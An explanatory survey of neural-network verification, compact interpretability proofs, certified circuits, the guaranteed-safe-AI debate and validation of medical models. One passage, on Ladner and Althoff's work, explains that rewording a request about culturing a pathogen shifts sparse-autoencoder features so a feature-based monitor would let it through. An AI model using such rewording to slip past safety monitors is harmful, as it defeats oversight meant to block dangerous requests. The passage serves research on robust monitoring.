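In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues published *Reluplex*, which extended the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear inequalities, to networks of ReLUs. Their program temporarily allows a ReLU's input and output to have inconsistent values, then corrects them. It considers the ReLU's two cases separately only when repeated corrections have failed.

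"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" tested its method on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers had compressed the system's very large table of advice into 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each. Each network takes five numbers that describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft and scores five possible advisories. The aircraft follows the advisory with the lowest score. Under one specification, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Some of the paper's checks took days, and some never finished.

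The same networks now appear in an annual competition for verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three verifiers settled all 186 ACAS Xu checks, with a limit of 116 seconds per check. They proved that the property held in 139 checks and found counterexamples in the other 47.

The competition has grown quickly. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) list 8 teams and 25 sets of checks. The 2026 results cover 13 verifiers and 30 sets. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 checks in the main track, or 94%. The table shows its results on six of the sets.

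| Networks | Weights | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifier for 200 kinds of image | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with mostly two-valued weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

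The number of weights is evidently not the main obstacle to verification. VGG16 is nearly 2,000 times the size of the transformers, yet the winner settled every check on it. When a specification allows only small changes to an image, few ReLUs can switch on or off, so the verifier has few cases to consider. Transformers also multiply activations by one another, which straight lines approximate poorly. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the transformers, though, because their set excludes the checks that a simple method could prove.

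Most of these specifications are local. Each transformer check, for instance, concerns one photograph and allows every pixel value to change by at most 1/255 of its range. A proof that the classification stays the same under such changes does not cover any other photograph. The ACAS Xu specifications are broader, since each covers a range of encounters between aircraft, but those networks have only five inputs.

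### Checking the verifier

A verifier is a program, so it can have bugs. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. One set of checks encodes 100 logical formulas whose answers are known in advance. Four verifiers answered all of them correctly, and a deliberately simple one gave 14 wrong answers. In another set, the designers hid counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find. On that set, α,β-CROWN lost points on one answer, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth overall, lost points on eight.

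Wrong proofs are hard to catch when nobody knows the right answer. A verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer checks, compared with the winner's 123. This may be real progress, but the designers of the test set had excluded cases where an attack could find a counterexample, and they warn that the set may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT also had ten answers marked wrong on other sets.

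The runner-up, Vibecheck, scored 2,279 points to the winner's 2,344, and none of its answers in the main track were marked wrong. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

Rounding can also invalidate a proof. Many verifiers model the network in exact real arithmetic, but a computer rounds after almost every operation, so the proof may not hold for the running program when an output is very close to its limit. The organisers now run each proposed counterexample through a fixed version of standard software and do not penalise a verifier for a discrepancy below 0.0001.

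One remedy is to have the verifier write out its proof so a smaller, independent program can check it, which Ladner and colleagues want to require eventually. Another is to define the network itself in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. In 2017 Daniel Selsam, Percy Liang and David Dill used Lean to prove that a machine learning system calculated its training updates correctly. *TorchLean* (2026) defines neural networks in Lean so that the same definitions can be used to run a model and to prove things about it, including how 32-bit numbers round. This leaves less unchecked software between the proof and the running model, but it does not make a hard search easier.

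### Replacing a network with a tree

Barceló and colleagues showed that many questions which are hard to answer for neural networks are easy for decision trees. Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama used this advantage in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). Their method, VIPER, turns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, from a neural network into a tree:

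1. Run the network and record the situations it meets and the actions it chooses.
2. Train a tree to imitate those actions, giving more weight to situations where a wrong action would be costly.
3. Let the tree act, and record what the network would have done in the situations that the tree reaches.
4. Add these examples to the data, repeat, and keep the tree that performs best.

The third step is necessary because a small mistake can take the tree into situations that never arose in the network's own games. A tree trained only on those games would have no examples of how to recover.

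Suppose such a tree controls a car, and the specification forbids accelerating when the gap to the car in front is under 10 metres. Each leaf covers a range of situations and prescribes one action. For every leaf that prescribes accelerating, a program can check whether the path to it allows a gap under 10 metres. A tree with 50 leaves needs at most 50 such checks.

Other specifications depend on what happens over many steps. Bastani and colleagues proved that their decision tree for a simplified version of Pong never loses, and that another keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart. The trees performed as well as the networks they imitated. But their inputs were a few meaningful numbers, such as the position of the ball, and a small tree would probably do badly with raw pixels.

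The proof applies only to the tree, so the developer has to use the tree in place of the network.

### Proofs that use an interpretation

Even if no small tree can replace a network, understanding the network may make it easier to prove something about it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using small transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest, a task they call Max-of-K (here K = 4). Each transformer has one attention head and no MLP layers. They trained 151 of these models from different random starting points, and the models were right on 99.92% of sequences on average.

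They first worked out how one model does the task and then confirmed that the others work in the same way. The attention head copies whatever it attends to, and each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. In the sequence 12, 35, 40, 37, the number 40 gets about 41 times as much attention as 37 and about 480 times as much as 35, which is roughly 97% of the total. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only about 0.01% of sequences consist entirely of such numbers.

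Each proof has two parts. One is a program $C$ that takes the weights of a model $M$ and calculates a number. The other is a mathematical argument that, for every model of this design,

$$C(M) \le \text{accuracy of } M.$$

Running $C$ on a particular model then gives a guaranteed minimum for the model's accuracy over all sequences. Running the program is nearly all the work, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations.

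The longest proof runs the model on all $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) sequences. It uses no understanding of the model and gives the exact accuracy.

A much shorter proof relies on the fact that attention takes a weighted average. For the sequence 12, 35, 40, 37, it keeps the largest number and the last one, and checks simpler sequences in which the other two numbers are equal, such as 12, 12, 40, 37 and 35, 35, 40, 37. If the model is right on all of these, it must be right on the original. The program has to consider at most $64^3 = 262{,}144$ combinations of three numbers, and it assumes they are in the order least favourable to the model.

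The shortest proofs avoid even these combinations by using the rest of the interpretation. For example, numbers well below the maximum get very little attention, so the program can treat them all as if they were the most harmful one. Gross and colleagues built 100 variants of this kind, for a total of 102 proof strategies. The table shows results for four of them, averaged over the 151 models.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
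|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | $2^{47}$ (141 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | $2^{25}$ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention depends on size | $2^{21}$ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, without the averaging trick | $2^{21}$ (2 million) | 34.9% |

The averaging trick deals with the weakness we saw in the two-unit network, where separate bounds ignored a shared input. Suppose two parts of a model add $10y$ and $z-10y$ to a score, where $y$ and $z$ are each 0 or 1. The total is $z$, so its minimum is 0. If we minimise the parts separately, we get 0 and −10, which add up to −10, because we used $y=0$ in the first part and $y=1$ in the second. To avoid this, we can average the second part over $z$, which gives $0.5-10y$, and move that average into the first part. The parts become $0.5$ and $z-0.5$, and their minima, 0.5 and −0.5, add up to the correct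 minimum of 0.

Gross and colleagues measured understanding by counting how many free numbers would still be needed to describe a model's behaviour if a proof's assumptions about the model's structure were correct. The count falls from about $2^{30}$ for the longest proof to $2^{14}$ for the second and $2^{13}$ for the third. Shorter proofs therefore used more understanding of the model, and they also provided some. Replacing part of the model with its average over the last number in the sequence barely weakened one proof, which showed that this part scarcely depends on that number.

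An interpretation that matches the model more closely gives a better guarantee for a proof of the same length. Some proofs assume that attention follows a single pattern, a preference for larger numbers. These proofs guaranteed higher accuracy for models that followed the pattern more closely, but closeness to the pattern accounted for at most 41% of the variation in the guarantees.

Compact proofs are an inefficient way to measure a model's average accuracy. Testing the model on ten thousand random sequences would estimate its accuracy to within about 0.06 percentage points, with 95% confidence, while the shortest useful proofs guarantee only about 70% accuracy. The proofs are more valuable as a test of an interpretation. A researcher can easily overlook a part of the model that does not fit the explanation, but a proof has to bound that part's effect, so a poor explanation gives a weak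 guarantee. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compared compact proofs with three other interpretability methods and called the proofs promising because they take many qualities of a good explanation into account.

### Errors that add up

Gross and colleagues could not shorten every part of the proof, and they name accumulating errors as the main obstacle to scaling up. The attention pattern in their models comes from multiplying several matrices. Replacing the final product with a single pattern causes only a small error. But when they simplified each matrix first, they had to allow for the worst way the small errors could combine. This made the bound on the total error orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee was worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors mostly cancel out in practice.

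Depth makes this worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) bounds the error after layer $l$ by

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \eta_l,$$

where $K_l$ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference and $\eta_l$ is the new error it adds. If every layer could double a difference, an error of 0.001 could exceed 1 after ten layers, even without any new errors.

The formula comes from an attempt to generate proofs without a person having to study each model. It starts from a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that describes many layers with one set of features. The bounds were informative within a single MLP layer, but too loose to guarantee anything about a whole model, even a small one trained on children's stories.

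Much of the new error arises when several features affect the same neuron. When a crosscoder was trained with a moderate penalty on this overlap, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved about 60% of the layer's contribution, compared with 10% for a standard crosscoder. The penalty makes the features easier to reason about, but proofs for the whole model are still infeasible.

Compact proofs have also helped evaluate competing interpretations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recount that two teams studied networks trained on the same algebraic task and reached incompatible explanations of the same model. Wilson Wu and colleagues gave a more detailed account of how such networks work, and *Interactions between crosscoder features* reports that this account led to a tighter guarantee from a proof of the same length. This is probably the best use of the method so far, although the networks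 are still very small.

### Proofs about circuits and features

Researchers can also try to prove that an interpretation matches the model, without proving that the model performs well. This would be useful because, in Drori's experiments, many pruned circuits matched the full model on the sentences used to find them but failed to match it on slightly different ones.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, search for circuits that must match the model throughout a region of inputs. They give the network and a copy of it the same input, and hold everything outside the circuit constant in the copy. A verifier then tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set amount. The search removes one component from the circuit at a time and puts it back if the proof fails.

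The researchers compared these circuits with ones tested only on sample images, using four image datasets. All the certified circuits matched the network throughout the region, compared with 9.5% to 46.5% of the others. The certified circuits were slightly larger, averaging 15.8 neurons for handwritten digits instead of 12.6. But each took between 3 and 50 minutes to find, while the others took less than a second. All the networks were small image models.

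Hadad and colleagues also show that a circuit may contain unnecessary parts even when removing any one part breaks it. Suppose a model should output $x_2$, and the circuit combines $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_1$ by "exclusive or", under which two identical inputs cancel out. Removing one copy of $x_1$ makes the output wrong, but removing both leaves it correct. They prove that the one-at-a-time search leaves no such unnecessary parts if adding parts never makes a matching circuit fail, and they describe a type of certificate that has this property.

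For language models, the proofs cover much less. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied two attention heads in GPT-2, which has 124 million weights. Earlier researchers had put both heads in the same category because they attend to an earlier copy of the current word. For each of 60 sentences, Zhang and colleagues tried to prove that each head's main target would stay the same if every number representing the words changed slightly. They succeeded on all 60 sentences for one head, but on only one sentence for the other.

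The researchers describe this difference as invisible to ordinary inspection, which seems too strong, because the less stable head attended to the earlier copy in only 36 of the 60 unaltered sentences, while the other did so in all 60. The certified changes were also much smaller than replacing one word with another. By the researchers' calibration, changes two to four times as large cover only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token. Both heads were in the first layer, where the method is strict. For deeper layers, the researchers estimate one source of error from samples and add a safety margin, so those results are not full proofs.

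Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, give reasons to worry about the features people read from sparse autoencoders. In one example, a request about culturing a pathogen activates features related to pathogens. After a minor rewording, the strongest features concern workplace culture, so a monitor that relied on them would let the request through. In GPT-2, replacing one word with a synonym could leave only about 11 of the 20 strongest features the same, on average across layers.

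Ladner and Althoff then used a verifier to prove a limit on how far an autoencoder's reconstruction can depart from the model's true activity. The discrepancy grew in later layers. Attacks also found actual inputs with larger errors in those layers, so loose bounds were not the only cause. Training the autoencoder using the verifier's bounds reduced the proven limit by about 90% in one layer. Even then, they could prove that a feature would survive a change of wording for only two or three of the 20 strongest features. Part of the instability may come from GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-word prediction after 21% of the single-word replacements. Ladner and Althoff examined each layer separately because verifiers cannot yet handle the whole model.

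### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to base AI safety on proofs of this kind. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose that an AI system should come with three components: a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

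Engineers already do this on a small scale. One set of checks in the 2026 competition concerns a drone's flight controller. A small neural network serves as the world model, predicting how the drone will move, and the specification requires stable flight. The winning verifier proved 68 of the 80 specifications and found counterexamples to the other 12. However, the proofs apply to a drone that moves exactly as the network predicts, which a real drone may not do in a gust of wind.

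The main objection to formal verification is that the most serious harms are hard to verify formally. Nobody has a formal definition of "do not help anyone to make a biological weapon" that a verifier could check against a model's weights. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. Proving that an AI system will not cause an epidemic would require a far better model of human biology and behaviour than any that exists, and measurements of the current state of the world that nobody could collect.

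Supporters of the programme accept that a guarantee is only as good as its world model. They reply that the model can allow for a range of outcomes instead of predicting everything exactly, as an engineer designs a bridge for the heaviest plausible load. The guarantee can then be a limit on the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues also treat each component as a matter of degree, so a developer could start with a narrow application and a partial specification. They expect AI to help write the models and specifications for people to review.

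Dickson doubted that AI would improve such models in time to help. Vibecheck's second place shows that AI can already help to build good verifiers, so finding proofs may become much easier. But a better verifier does not define harm, so Doshi-Velez and Kim's problem of incompleteness remains. Validation has to address whether a written specification is the right one.

The programme is most convincing where harm is measured by a quantity already in the world model, such as the distance between two aircraft. It is much less convincing for language. For example, one of the sentence classifiers in the competition is meant to recognise when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. For each such question, its designers generated paraphrases and converted the question and its paraphrases into lists of 30 numbers. The specification requires the classifier to give the right answer everywhere in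 the smallest box that contains those lists. Many points in the box correspond to no sentence, so a counterexample may be harmless. Other ways of asking the question fall outside the box, so a proof about the box would not cover them.

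## How is a model validated for its intended use?

Testing a model on held-out cases cannot reveal a fault that runs through all the data, because those cases share the fault and a model that has learned it scores higher. Validation therefore requires finding out how the data were produced and whether the same patterns will hold where people use the model.

### The model that learned asthma was safe

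In the mid-1990s, an American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Hospitals could then admit the patients at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks predicted best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the project decided not to use the neural networks on patients.

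The project had also tried a method that learns if-then rules, and one of the rules it learned was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. This pattern was real in the data because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Without hospital treatment, they would have been in much more danger than average.

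For a patient with features $x$, the hospital records allow an estimate of

$$P(\text{death} \mid x, \text{ usual treatment}),$$

but a doctor who is thinking of sending the patient home needs to know

$$P(\text{death} \mid x, \text{ treatment at home}).$$

Suppose 5% of asthma patients die under the usual treatment and 25% would die at home. A model that predicts 5% will do well on any test set from the same hospitals, but doctors who follow it will send home the people who most need hospital care. A corrected model that predicts 25% will score poorly on the same test.

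The researchers knew several ways to correct the network for asthma, such as removing the feature or retraining without these patients, but they were more worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, and the network might then have advised sending them home. They chose logistic regression instead. The regression model had learned the same thing about asthma, but a person could see the weight and change it.

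Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a GAM on one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. The model consisted of 56 graphs, one for each feature and ten for pairs of features. Its AUC on test patients was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the better of two black-box models. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, since these patients may be treated earlier and receive more care. According to the AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a later talk, the network from the 1990s had probably learned the pattern for chest pain too.

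A GAM is easy to edit because each graph adds a separate amount to the log-odds of death. In this dataset 10.9% of patients died, so the odds of death were 0.122. Suppose the asthma graph lowers the log-odds by 0.3. A patient with asthma who is otherwise average then has odds of $0.122 \times e^{-0.3} = 0.090$, or a risk of 8.3%. If the doctors delete the graph, the risk returns to 10.9%. If they redraw it to add 0.5 instead, the risk becomes 16.7%. They can't tell from the records which figure is right, because so few of these patients went without intensive care, so they have to take the number from other evidence.

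Unlike deleting the asthma graph, deleting the feature and retraining could let the model recover part of the asthma effect from a related feature, such as wheezing. Caruana and colleagues warn that the graphs show correlations, not causes, and change when features are added or removed.

The graphs also revealed problems with the records. The heart rate was recorded as zero for 91% of patients, because zero stood for a rate that was normal or that nobody had measured. The records contained no rates between 40 and 120. The risk jumped at the ages of 67 and 86, perhaps because people retire at about 65 and doctors may treat the very old differently.

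Validation has to start from a stated use, because a model that suits one use may not suit another. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the unedited model works well for a health insurer, who wants to predict deaths under the usual treatment, which is what the records show. The same model needs repair before a doctor uses it to choose a treatment.

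The asthma rule is weak evidence that readable models are safe, although this case is often cited as proof, because the researchers already knew about the rule when they examined the GAM. The graphs for lung disease and chest pain are better evidence because nobody was looking for the patterns they revealed. Even so, someone with medical knowledge had to find those patterns suspicious, and the apartment-pricing experiments showed how easily people overlook the mistakes of a model they can read.

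### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

An image classifier has no graph for each feature, so a fault like the asthma rule is much harder to see. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland. A network trained on both sets had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

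The first figure was high largely because the network could distinguish the two hospitals. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from NIH, so most patients with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and most without it came from NIH. Ranking the patients by hospital alone would give an AUC of 0.861. Knowing the hospital doesn't help rank patients within a single hospital, and there the network scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

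Another network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two places. One clue was a metal token that technicians put beside the patient to mark left or right. But when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence, so cropping out the token would not have solved the problem.

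To test whether the difference in disease rates caused the problem, Zech and colleagues drew samples of 10,000 patients from each hospital. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% and varied each hospital's share of the cases.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC at these hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
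| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network trained on equal rates did worst on data from its own hospitals and best in Indiana. A developer who chose among the five networks in the usual way, by testing them on data from their own hospitals, would have picked the one that did worst elsewhere. The Indiana figures have a margin of about 0.09 either way, because only 39 of the 3,807 X-rays there showed pneumonia. Networks also do not always do clearly worse at a new hospital. One trained only at Mount Sinai fell from 0.802 to 0.717 at NIH, but its drop to 0.756 in Indiana was not statistically significant.

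Early detectors of COVID-19 had an extreme form of this fault. Many developers took all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks this way, with 408 positive images collected mainly from scientific publications and negative ones from NIH. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. The researchers then trained networks on the Spanish data, expecting fewer shortcuts because both kinds of image came from the same region, but those networks also did much worse on images from other sources.

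Classifiers can still lose accuracy on data from new sources. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) reports a tuberculosis classifier that was nearly perfect on held-back images from its own source but much less accurate on two outside collections. A better network design may not help much. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) cites a comparison across four large X-ray collections in which no design was consistently robust and the data was the main cause of failure.

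Developers can look for shortcuts in a dataset before training a model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each detect one kind of shortcut, such as image sharpness. If such a network can separate positive X-rays from negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The researchers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, and none in three collections curated by medical professionals. The method finds only the kinds of shortcut that someone has built a detector for.

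Testing at other hospitals can also miss a shortcut that works everywhere. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, and many archived X-rays of collapsed lungs show one. Zech and colleagues warn that a network may learn to detect the drain. It could then pass a test on archived images from any hospital and still miss collapsed lungs in new emergency patients, who have no drain yet. As with asthma, the data reflect treatment that patients have not yet received when the doctor needs the prediction.

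### Can an explanation reveal a fault that nobody suspects?

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that developers should also examine what a network relies on. Their saliency maps, which colour each part of an image by its influence on the output, often highlighted the left and right markers and the edges of the X-ray. To test the markers' influence, they swapped them between a positive image and a negative one. The network's predicted log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. Both changes were larger than at least 99% of those from swapping random patches of the same size.

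The swap is stronger evidence than the maps, because some maps barely depend on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo, Justin Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained image network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, and redrew the maps. A map that explains what the network has learned should change completely. Some kinds did, but those from a method called guided backpropagation hardly changed when the upper layers were random. They mostly traced the edges of objects, which can look like a sensible explanation.

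DeGrave and colleagues also had a good idea of what to look for, because they knew about the markers from Zech's study. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens when the user doesn't know what to look for. They trained networks to estimate the age of children's bones from hand X-rays. To produce faulty networks, they added a hospital tag to every training image of a child before puberty. They counted a network as faulty only if adding the tag to other images made it choose that age group more than 85% of the time, and as sound only if this happened less than 10% of the time.

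They then compared saliency maps using a measure of visual similarity, where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. An ideal map for a faulty network given a tagged image would highlight only the tag.

| Method | Faulty network, tagged image: similarity to the ideal map | Sound network, tagged image: similarity to the same map | Untagged image: similarity between faulty and sound networks |
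|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

Someone who suspects the tag and has a tagged image can see the tag in a faulty network's map. But sound networks' maps also highlight the tag to some extent, which would cause false alarms. On untagged images, guided backpropagation gives much the same map for both networks. The other three methods give different maps, but an engineer normally has no sound copy of the network for comparison, and a map of an untagged image cannot point to a tag. When the shortcut was a blurred background instead, all four methods performed poorly even if the user knew about the blur.

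Adebayo and colleagues also recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. They rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some saw saliency maps, some saw the training images that most influenced a prediction, and some saw scores from TCAV, a method that measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user has chosen. The table gives the median ratings.

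| Help | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warned about possible shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and the TCAV scores rejected the faulty model. The researchers conclude that none of the methods works when the shortcut is unknown. This is reasonable given the ratings, though saliency maps and TCAV made people less enthusiastic about the faulty model than the sound one. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a different measure and argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts.

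### Readable features from random directions

Sparse autoencoders seem better suited to finding unknown faults, because they produce a list of features without anyone having to specify a fault in advance. A reviewer could then notice a feature that should not be there. This only works if the model uses the listed features, and a readable description is poor evidence that it does. In 2025, Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on untrained language models with random weights, and the features were about as interpretable as those from trained models.

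In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. They first tested autoencoders on artificial data made from 3,200 known features, of which about 20 were active at a time and some were much more common than others. Four autoencoder designs each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but three found only 7% to 9% of the true features and the fourth found 43%. The features they found were almost all among the most common, which is a serious weakness when looking for a rare fault.

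The researchers then trained autoencoders on two real language models and compared them with versions in which part of the autoencoder stayed at or near its random starting point. The restricted versions scored almost as well on the usual tests. When an AI model used a feature's description to predict when the feature was active, its accuracy was 0.87 for the restricted versions and 0.90 for the fully trained ones. The restricted versions scored 0.69 for identifying a known concept from a single feature, compared with 0.72 for the fully trained ones, and 0.73 for changing one fact in the language model's output without disturbing others, compared with 0.72.

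In the most successful restricted version, the directions were still partly trained. Each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a random direction, which left up to 36% of its squared length free to learn. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the share of variation that the autoencoder reproduced fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the score for changing facts fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6, so training the directions does help. They present their results as a criticism of the tests and suggest that new designs should have to beat these baselines by a clear margin. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that autoencoders can behave alike without having the same features.

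Suspicions from these explanations, like those from a surrogate tree, need to be tested on the model itself. DeGrave and colleagues did this when they swapped the markers.

### What model builders do

Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 people from 20 companies about how they check their models. Many said that overall statistics were not enough. A doctor who worked on a model of hospital deaths wanted above all to prevent "catastrophic misclassification", such as failing to treat a critically ill patient. A few such errors would hardly affect average accuracy.

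Builders commonly wrote test cases, examples where the model should give a known answer. They usually wrote these with people Hong and colleagues call model breakers: experts in the subject, product managers, and auditors who check legal requirements. They also searched for unusual cases where the model might fail. Several builders had tried LIME and SHAP to find out why a particular case went wrong, but many felt uneasy about them. One found that LIME gave very different results between runs, and that SHAP was consistent but only an estimate.

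Builders also ranked the features by importance and looked for implausible ones. One consultant said the top features were usually banal and the interesting ones started around the fifth. Similarly, in the pneumonia case, a reviewer who looked only at the strongest effects, such as age, could have missed chest pain.

Checking continued after release. Many interviewees said that problems appeared only once a model was in use, often because the incoming data had changed, and that it could take days to find out whether the model or the surrounding software was at fault. Some also admitted that just having an explanation could reassure colleagues. The interviews describe practice before large language models. Hong and colleagues also recruited people with interpretability experience, so other companies may do less.

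### What regulators ask for

American bank supervisors set out their expectations for models in 2011, in a letter known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 they replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It describes three parts of validation:

- conceptual soundness: reviewing the design, the assumptions, the choice of data and the developer's tests;
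- outcomes analysis: comparing the model's outputs with what happened;
- ongoing monitoring: checking that the model still works as customers, products and markets change.

Under the first part, the guidance mentions interpretability as one option. Where evaluating a model's theory is impractical, a bank may find "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" more practical. A bank could therefore validate a black box without explaining it. The guidance is not binding, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can act against unsafe practices. It excludes generative AI and AI agents, which it calls novel and rapidly evolving. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance*, the agencies intend to ask for information about those systems. A separate law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, does require lenders to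 give refused applicants specific reasons.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices for safety and effectiveness, and mostly asks for evidence of performance. In draft guidance on devices that use AI, published in January 2025, it recommended that developers test on data independent of the training data, report results for different groups of patients, describe the model's limits to users, and plan how to monitor the model, but it did not ask for a model that a person can read.

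Interpretable software has a legal advantage in the United States in one situation. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises doctors does not count as a medical device, and so avoids FDA review, if the doctor can independently review the basis for its advice. A pneumonia scorecard might qualify, but the exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, such as an X-ray classifier.

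The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) goes furthest towards requiring explanations. Its concept paper of March 2024 covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them in aviation. Applicants must define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the data cover those conditions, and provide evidence that the model will perform well on new inputs. Under the paper's explainability objectives, engineers and investigators need enough information to understand how the system behaved, and pilots and other users need explanations that suit the task and arrive in time to be useful. EASA accepts that it may be impossible to understand a model fully, and asks for other safeguards to cover the remaining risk. In November 2025 it began consulting on formal guidance for trustworthy AI that builds on this work.

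### A validation file for one model

A validation file collects the evidence that a model suits a particular use. For the pneumonia GAM, with a hospital that wants to use it in the emergency department, the file could contain the following:

- Intended use: to help doctors decide which adults with pneumonia they can safely treat at home. The file should rule out other uses, such as deciding who needs intensive care.
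- Data: 14,199 patients, 46 features and 1,542 deaths, with the dates and hospitals. It should explain that a heart rate of zero means normal or unmeasured, and that the deaths occurred under the usual treatment.
- Tests on outside data: results from hospitals that supplied no training data, with the AUC and a comparison of predicted and actual deaths at each level of risk. The number of deaths matters more than the number of patients, as the 39 pneumonia cases in Indiana show. These tests share the asthma problem, so the file also needs evidence about patients who were treated at home. Past records are of limited help, because doctors sent home the patients who looked healthiest. A careful trial could start with the patients at lowest risk.
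- Review of the logic: the doctors' verdict on each of the 56 graphs, with reasons. For asthma, chest pain and lung disease, it should record what the doctors changed and where they got the new values. It should also warn that these changes may lower the model's score on the old test data.
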